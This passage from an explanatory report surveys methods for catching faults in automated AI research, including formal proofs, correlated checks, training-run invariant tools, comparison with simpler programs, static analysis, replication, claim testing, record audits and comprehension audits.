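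People could instead examine a few changes in depth. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, who must explain it without AI help. If those people do not understand 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The proposal is untested, and people can understand a change and still overlook a fault in it.

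### What a formal proof guarantees

Tests cover only chosen inputs, but a formal proof can cover all possible inputs. A programmer or an agent writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker then checks each step. If it accepts a proof that a sorting function returns the same items in increasing order, the function does so for every list the specification allows.

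The guarantee holds only if the compiler and the hardware work as the proof assumes and the checker itself is sound. A proof about exact numbers also does not cover the rounding errors that occur when a GPU trains a neural network.

Formal proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years, including the development of tools. AI systems that can write formal proofs of research-level mathematics can probably also prove properties of many small programs, since some proof languages, such as Lean, are also programming languages. Ordinary software is harder to verify because it often relies on libraries that have no formal specification, and its developers may never have stated exactly what it should do.

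As proofs get easier to produce, more of the remaining risk is in the specification. Suppose an agent specifies that gradient accumulation must return the average of the micro-batches' mean losses. The checker will accept a proof that the program does this, but the program will still return the wrong loss when the micro-batches differ in length, because the specification contains the same mistake as the code.

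Refactoring largely avoids this problem, because the old program can serve as the specification. A proof that the old and new versions always give the same output rules out regressions in that output.

### When two checks miss the same faults

Suppose tests catch 70% of faults and a reviewer also catches 70%. Out of 100 faults, the tests miss 30. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the tests', the reviewer catches 21 of those 30, and 9 get through. If the reviewer misses exactly the faults that the tests miss, all 30 get through.

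More generally, if each check misses a share *m* of the faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 30%, this is 9% plus 21% times *ρ*.

| Correlation between misses | Faults caught by the tests | Further faults caught by the reviewer | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 0% | 30% |

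The uncaught share can also be below 9% if the reviewer is especially good at finding what the tests miss. A mediocre second check that looks for different problems can therefore be more useful than a better one that looks for the same problems as the first.

If the same model writes the code and its tests, both are likely to contain the same mistakes. For example, a model that misreads "up to 30 kg" as "less than 30 kg" may write code that rejects a 30 kg parcel and a test that passes because it expects the rejection.

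In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tested five language models on small Python tasks. They collected faulty programs the models had written, then asked the same models to write tests. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program, and about 25% when it wrote them in a fresh conversation with only the task description.

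Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests did not close the gap, and neither did writing more tests. Tests written from the description alone caught more faults, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that these tests had better expected values, though they did not measure this directly.

The researchers excluded the easiest faults, kept the hardest one for each task, and tested mostly small models, so the 14% and 25% are not general catch rates. But the remedy takes little work, since an agent can write the tests from the request, in a separate conversation, before it has seen any code.

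A model that reviews its own code in a new conversation still has the weaknesses built into it. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and the reviewer found a smaller share of known problems in Codex's code than in people's. This could be because the writer and reviewer miss the same kinds of problems, but Codex's faults might also be harder to find. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code reviews. In the survey, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written.

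Switching to another company's model for the review probably helps, but only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or shared a base design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across developers. Multiple-choice questions are very different from code review, so the size of the effect may differ there.

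A team can measure the overlap in its checks by planting faults and recording which ones each check misses. If the tests miss 30 of 100 planted faults, the team can judge what the reviewer adds by counting how many of those 30 it catches.

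## Checking training runs and research claims

A training program can pass every check on its code and still go wrong when it trains a real model. This happened in 2022 during the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, on 384 GPUs. Several GPUs held copies of the same small layers, which should have stayed identical. A bug made the program limit the size of these layers' gradients on only one GPU, so the copies drifted apart. Nothing crashed, and the loss looked normal. The developers noticed after ten days, while investigating another problem.

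### Rules taken from healthy training runs

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, present a tool called TrainCheck that would have caught the BLOOM bug almost at once. It checks invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout training, and it works them out from programs that are believed to be correct:

1. It runs the healthy programs and records their function calls and the state of the model and optimiser.
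2. It proposes rules by filling in templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this function runs before that one".
3. It tests each rule on the recordings. If a rule holds only sometimes, it looks for a condition that separates the two kinds of case, and drops the rule if it finds none.
4. During a new training run, it checks each rule wherever its condition applies.

The third step matters for a case like BLOOM. The rule "weights are the same on every GPU" usually fails, because large models split most layers across GPUs. A run on only two GPUs was enough for TrainCheck to find that the rule does hold for the layers that the program copies instead of splitting.

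The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size found only two. TrainCheck missed a miscalculated number of steps, which ended training early, and a fault that lost some weights when the program saved the model. It had no rule for either fault because it does not track ordinary numbers or local variables.

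With 100 rules, TrainCheck typically slowed realistic training by less than 2%, though tiny test programs took up to 1.6 times as long. On 63 programs without known bugs, the false positive rate was below 2% when the rules came from five or six similar programs. The rate was usually no higher when the rules came from a different type of program, because many of those rules did not apply. But in one debugging case with a real fault, 48 of 100 alerts were irrelevant, some because the new program did not use the same dropout rate as the example.

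TrainCheck also interferes with torch.compile, so it can't check compiled code. To save time, it records a short fingerprint of each array instead of its values, so it can detect that two copies differ but not that a loss is too high. It would probably have missed the gradient accumulation fault, where the program called the right functions in the right order but averaged wrongly. If the healthy examples contained the same fault, the rules drawn from them could not expose it either.

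Few laboratories seem to check training this closely. In a March talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) said that current practice still relied on coarse, noisy measurements.

### Comparing a run with a simpler version

Haitian Jiang and colleagues, a different team from TrainCheck's, designed TTrace to check the numbers computed by a program that trains on many GPUs against those from a simpler program that trains a small version of the model on one GPU.

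Even two correct programs will not match exactly. Computers round the result of each calculation, and splitting a sum across GPUs changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. TTrace estimates how large these harmless differences should be:

1. It runs one training step of the simpler program and saves the intermediate results.
2. It repeats the step after disturbing the input by about one rounding error. The differences show how much rounding alone could change each result.
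3. It runs the distributed program with the same weights and data, and reassembles the pieces that the GPUs hold.
4. It flags any result whose relative error, ‖*A* − *B*‖ ÷ ‖*A*‖, is well above the estimate. *A* is the simpler program's result, *B* is the distributed program's, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares.
5. To locate the bug, it gives each part of the two programs the same input, so that an error in one part cannot spread to the next.

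The method works because rounding errors stay small. The researchers proved, under some assumptions, that the expected error grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In tests with 128 layers, correct programs differed by around the size of a single rounding error, while the two bugs they plotted caused differences about 100 times as large.

TTrace found all 11 known bugs it was tested on in NVIDIA's training software, and three new ones. It took 54 seconds to find the word-lookup bug described earlier, which took 6 hours and 40 minutes to show up in the loss. But TTrace compares only one training step, so it cannot expose a fault that first appears on the fifth call, as one PyTorch compiler bug did. It also misses any fault shared by the two programs it compares. TrainVerify, by Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), instead uses formal proof to check that the plan for splitting a model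 across GPUs matches the model's specification.

A fault can also appear after training, in the software that runs the model. This could spoil an experiment, because researchers would blame the model for the low score. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on one benchmark. The program limited how much earlier text every layer could use, when only some layers should have had that limit. Developers spent months on wrong explanations for the drop in accuracy.

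Their system, Ekka, compares the faulty software with a slower, trusted program. Language models first match up the parts of the two programs, which may have different names and structures. For each part, Ekka then calculates

error ratio = ‖*T* − *F*‖ ÷ ‖*R* − *F*‖,

where *T* is the output of the software under test, *R* is the trusted program's output at the same low precision, and *F* is the trusted program's output at full precision. If the only problem is rounding, the ratio should be close to 1. In the researchers' tests, 99% of the correct parts had ratios below about 1.4, while the faulty parts ranged from 3.1 to over 1,000. Ekka reports the first part where the ratio rises and stays high.

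In a test on 17 real bugs, Ekka could list three suspected parts per attempt. It identified the faulty part in 80% of first attempts, and in 88% of cases when it had five attempts. Each diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also found the causes of four unsolved bugs. Because it is a diagnostic tool, someone first has to suspect that the output is wrong.

### Reading the script before it runs

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can find a fault before an agent spends money on training. scicode-lint, the tool that Samsonau used on published research code, looks for 66 kinds of mistake. A large language model writes a question about each kind in advance, and a small model running locally answers the questions for each file in 1 to 2.5 minutes.

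The tool's precision, the share of its warnings that are right, varies widely.

| What it checked | Precision | Share of faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage when preparing data, in notebooks labelled by people | 65% | 100% |
| Repeated use of the same test data, in the same notebooks | 80% | 18% |
| All kinds of mistake, in code from papers not used to refine the tool | 54% | unknown |
| Mistakes in AI training, in the same papers | 11% | unknown |

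The tool is therefore useful for finding leakage in data preparation, where about one warning in three is false. For training loops, it gives so many false warnings that developers would probably ignore it. TrainCheck is a better choice there, and it caught a missing gradient reset. A language model judged the warnings about papers, so the last two precision figures are less certain than the first two.

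Some faults can't be found from the code alone. A support vector machine, a common method for sorting data into classes, can perform badly if one column runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 1,000,000, so whether a script needs to rescale its columns depends on the data. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (Meijer, Sandahl and Varró, 2026) presents an analyser that uses both the code and the data. It traces each dataset through the script and checks whether the result suits the model. In a trial on 21 notebooks, it reported faults in five. Seven of its 17 warnings depended on the data, and five of those seven were right. The other two were wrong because the tool had used only a sample of the data.

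A larger, later study, *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (Meijer, Ohl and colleagues, 2026), looked at the use of random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. It found 595 faults in 451 notebooks. Of the faults, 435 were missing random seeds. A missing seed makes a result hard to repeat but does not make it wrong. More serious faults included converting categories to numbers separately for the training and validation data, so that the same category could get two different numbers. Excluding missing seeds, the share of affected notebooks is probably close to the 12% to 18% reported in the abstract.

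Two reviewers checked a sample of the warnings. They agreed on 31 and judged 29 of those correct (94%, though the paper reports 91%). Nobody measured how many faults the tool missed. Over 90% of the analyses took less than a second, so an agent could run the tool after every edit. The tool can also work from summary statistics if the data is confidential.

### Repeating an accepted experiment

When a change produces a better score, a laboratory has to find out why. Luck, a bug and a good idea can all lead to the same score, and telling them apart takes several kinds of repetition.

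**New seeds.** Retraining the old and new versions with several seeds shows whether the gain came from one lucky run. Someone has to confirm that the seeds changed, because in one test of automated replication, described below, agents reused the original seed or data order in three of the four batches that supported a claim.

**A sealed test set** is data that neither the agents nor the program that selects experiments can read. A separate program scores the final model on it. Like the second test set described earlier, it corrects inflated scores but leaves some chance error.

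An **ablation** removes one accepted change and retrains the model. An unchanged score suggests that the change was not helping. When Prime Intellect ran ablations, removing some components improved its record. Ablations can mislead if two changes each give the model access to the answers. Removing either one leaves the score high, so both look useless even though together they account for the whole gain.

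Researchers can test for this kind of leak by shuffling all the labels before the program starts, which removes any real link between the data and the labels. A correct program would then do no better than chance. The leaking program in the earlier example with 100 patients would still seem to predict the shuffled labels, because it chooses its measurements using the test patients.

**A fresh implementation** is a program that another agent writes from a description of the idea, without seeing the first version. *The Implementation Lottery* found that fresh programs gained less than the selected program. In the earlier illustration, 10 of 44 accepted changes contained a fault that raised the score. If each fault has a 10% chance of recurring in a fresh program, about one of the 10 would recur. The fresh version also needs its own scoring code, because a fault in shared scoring code would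 raise both scores.

Fresh code can also be broken. In that illustration, 20% of the programs for good ideas did not work, so fresh versions would fail for about five of the 24 real improvements. When two versions disagree, someone should look for the reason before rejecting the idea. Even programs written by careful programmers can give different results. Samsonau cites experiments by Hatton in 1997, in which agreement between independent versions of the same algorithms fell from six significant figures to one.

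### Finding out when a regression began

A laboratory can also rerun an experiment at regular intervals with the same data and settings. A worse result then suggests a regression in the shared code, libraries or hardware.

If the cause is in the project's history, bisection can find it. The team tests the version halfway between the last good result and the first bad one, then repeats this on the half that contains the change from good to bad. Eight tests are enough for 200 commits. Gu and colleagues found that developers already use this method for silent faults in the software that runs language models.

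Random variation makes bisection much harder. Take the earlier case where the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0082 and a fault raises it by 0.01. With 11 runs of each version, a comparison detects the fault 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If about half of the eight versions tested contain the fault, the chance that all eight answers are right is roughly

0.8⁴ × 0.95⁴ ≈ 33%.

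So the team would probably blame the wrong commit. Training each version about 33 times would make each answer right 99% of the time and all eight right about 92% of the time, but the search would take over 260 training runs.

Comparing a single training step takes far less compute than retraining the model at each commit. The team saves a set of weights, a batch of data, and the loss and gradients they produce, then repeats that step with the code at each commit. If the commits were not meant to change the calculation, the first one whose loss or gradients differ from the saved values by more than rounding error introduced the fault. This method fails if the fault appears only later in training, or if many of the commits changed the calculation on purpose.

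Regular reruns also help stop defects from accumulating. Suppose a team reruns the experiment after every 20 changes and repairs half of the latent defects each time. That adds about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of repair per change, enough to bring the runaway case in the accumulation model below its threshold. A real rerun would find only defects that affect what it measures, so the fixed experiment should measure properties that researchers otherwise rarely test, such as whether the filter for dangerous texts still works. Reruns will not reveal a fault that was present in the first run, because every later run has it too.

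### Testing a written claim

A paper can report the wrong number even when the experiment was correct. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces ARATest, which checks whether a claim agrees with its evidence. An agent first records which numbers the claim compares, which cases it covers and how to treat rounding. Fixed code then determines whether the claim holds, is violated or is inconclusive, so the same evidence always gets the same verdict.

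Recording which cases a claim covers prevents some false alarms. One paper claimed that a new measure predicted accuracy better than the usual one on four named datasets. The usual measure did better on a fifth dataset, but the claim explicitly excluded it, so ARATest judged that the claim held.

The researchers tried ARATest on 243 claims from 33 papers and projects. Only 54 could be turned into a faithful test with usable evidence. Of these, 32 held, eight were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Most of the other claims needed a different method, such as a mathematical proof.

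Two of the eight violations were numerical errors in published papers, and the papers' authors confirmed both. One paper stated that its method trained a model 8.4 times faster than a competing method, but its table gave times of 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. The 8.4 matched an earlier version of the paper, so someone had probably updated the table but not the sentence. Two more violations were smaller mismatches in the original work. The other four came from the records that AI had compiled from the papers. In one of these, two column headings were swapped.

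To compare ARATest with language models, the researchers planted 553 faults in result tables. ARATest found them all and raised no false alarms on 19 correct cases. Two versions of a language-model judge found 342 and 319. These counts understate the judges' accuracy, because the judges often rejected a claim correctly but pointed to a different discrepancy. The version without a calculator gave the right overall verdict in 458 of 504 cases. All 553 faults were in tables from only two papers, and the test assumed that the claim had been translated correctly.

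ARATest can also have an agent rerun the original code. Four of six such tests supported the claim and two were inconclusive. One test showed that the setting stated in a paper differed from the one in its released code, and that the difference changed the results. In a longer trial without human review, only seven of 60 scheduled runs produced a complete report. Most of the failures were caused by problems with the agents, the software or the shared computer.

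Checking a claim against a table cannot reveal that faulty code produced the table. For that, a checker needs the experiment's code and records.

### Auditing the research record

DiscoveryAgent (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) is a research system that saves its work at every step, including its code, results and reasoning. Separate audit agents have access to these records and can trace a claim to the analysis behind it, rerun that analysis or restore an earlier version of the project.

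The audit agents helped uncover a real case of data leakage, in which the system had gained access to the test set while developing a model. The researchers found the round where this happened, went back to an earlier version, blocked the access and repeated the affected work. Without the saved versions, they might have had to discard the whole project.

The researchers also inserted errors into the system's records, and an audit agent identified them with an F1 score of 96.5%. Reviewers in BOBA-Bench, who could also run code, did little better than guessing, but their task was very different. BOBA-Bench used mistakes that had already got past the agent that made them, while an inserted error may contradict other parts of the record. The audit agent could also see how the work had developed, while the reviewers saw only finished code. Luo and colleagues likewise found that a reviewer did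 much better with logs and code than with the paper alone. The 96.5% score is therefore weak evidence of how many natural mistakes an auditor would miss, especially if a mistaken assumption runs through the entire record.

People also found more errors with an audit agent's help. The share of their reported findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high as for people who had only the paper and code. The abstract gives a larger ratio, 14 times as many valid errors as in manual review. The people with the agent also had fuller records, which may account for some of this advantage.

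### Whether anyone understands the work

All these checks depend on someone knowing what the experiment was supposed to do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes interviews in which independent auditors ask people to explain randomly chosen work without help from AI. These interviews would test for that knowledge directly.

If a laboratory does not understand a quarter of its work, 17 audits are almost certain to find at least one failure. If the share is only 1%, finding one with 99% probability takes 459 audits. Such audits can therefore reveal a widespread lack of understanding, but they are a poor way to find a single misunderstood experiment.

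An auditor could ask the researcher for a prediction, which would make the test harder to pass with a rehearsed answer. For example, the researcher might predict what will happen to the loss if the micro-batches have unequal lengths, and the auditor would then run the program to check. A wrong prediction could reveal either a gap in the researcher's understanding or a fault in the code. Auditors should come from outside the team that did the research, since its members may share the same misunderstanding.

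### A sequence for a laboratory

A laboratory could combine these checks in roughly the order below. Those that need the fewest resources come first, so that fewer faulty programs reach the more demanding ones.

| When | Check | Fault it is there to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before merging a change | existing tests, new tests written from the request alone, and a comparison of old and new outputs after a refactoring | regressions in behaviour that someone can specify |
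| Before training | static analysis of the script and data | data leakage, unsuitable data and missing seeds |
| At the first training step | comparison with a simpler program | wrong calculations across several GPUs |
| During training | invariants from healthy runs | copies that drift apart, and missing or misplaced steps |
| After a good score | new seeds, a sealed test set, ablations and shuffled labels | luck, overfitting, useless changes and leaks |
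| Before building on an idea | a fresh implementation with its own scoring code | faults that raised the score |
| After every 20 changes or so | a fixed reference experiment, then bisection if it gets worse | regressions that got past the earlier checks |
| Before publishing | claim tests and an audit of the full record | wrong numbers and undisclosed changes to the data or method |
| At random | a comprehension audit | work that nobody responsible for it understands |

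A small project would not need every row. For example, a model that trains on one GPU needs no comparison across GPUs. The full sequence is mainly worth the effort for code that many experiments share, such as a data loader or scoring routine.

The studies measured these checks separately, so the share of faults that all of them would miss is unknown. That share will probably be higher if one model writes the code, the tests and the fresh implementation, since all three may then contain the same mistake.

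None of the checks would reliably catch a mistake in the question itself. If the written description specifies the wrong measure of success, the tests, the fresh implementation and the claim test can all support a meaningless result. An auditor might notice, but only by questioning the goal as well as the work. The checks also miss damage to any property that nobody has thought to measure.

Most of the later checks examine only ideas that scored well, so they cannot catch a good idea that scored badly because its code was broken. Reimplementing a random sample of the rejected ideas would rarely help. In the earlier illustration, only 6 of the 956 rejected changes were real improvements, so a sample of 50 would usually contain none. The laboratory would do better to retry the rejected ideas that had the strongest reasons behind them, or whose programs crashed, stopped early or scored far worse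 than anyone could explain.
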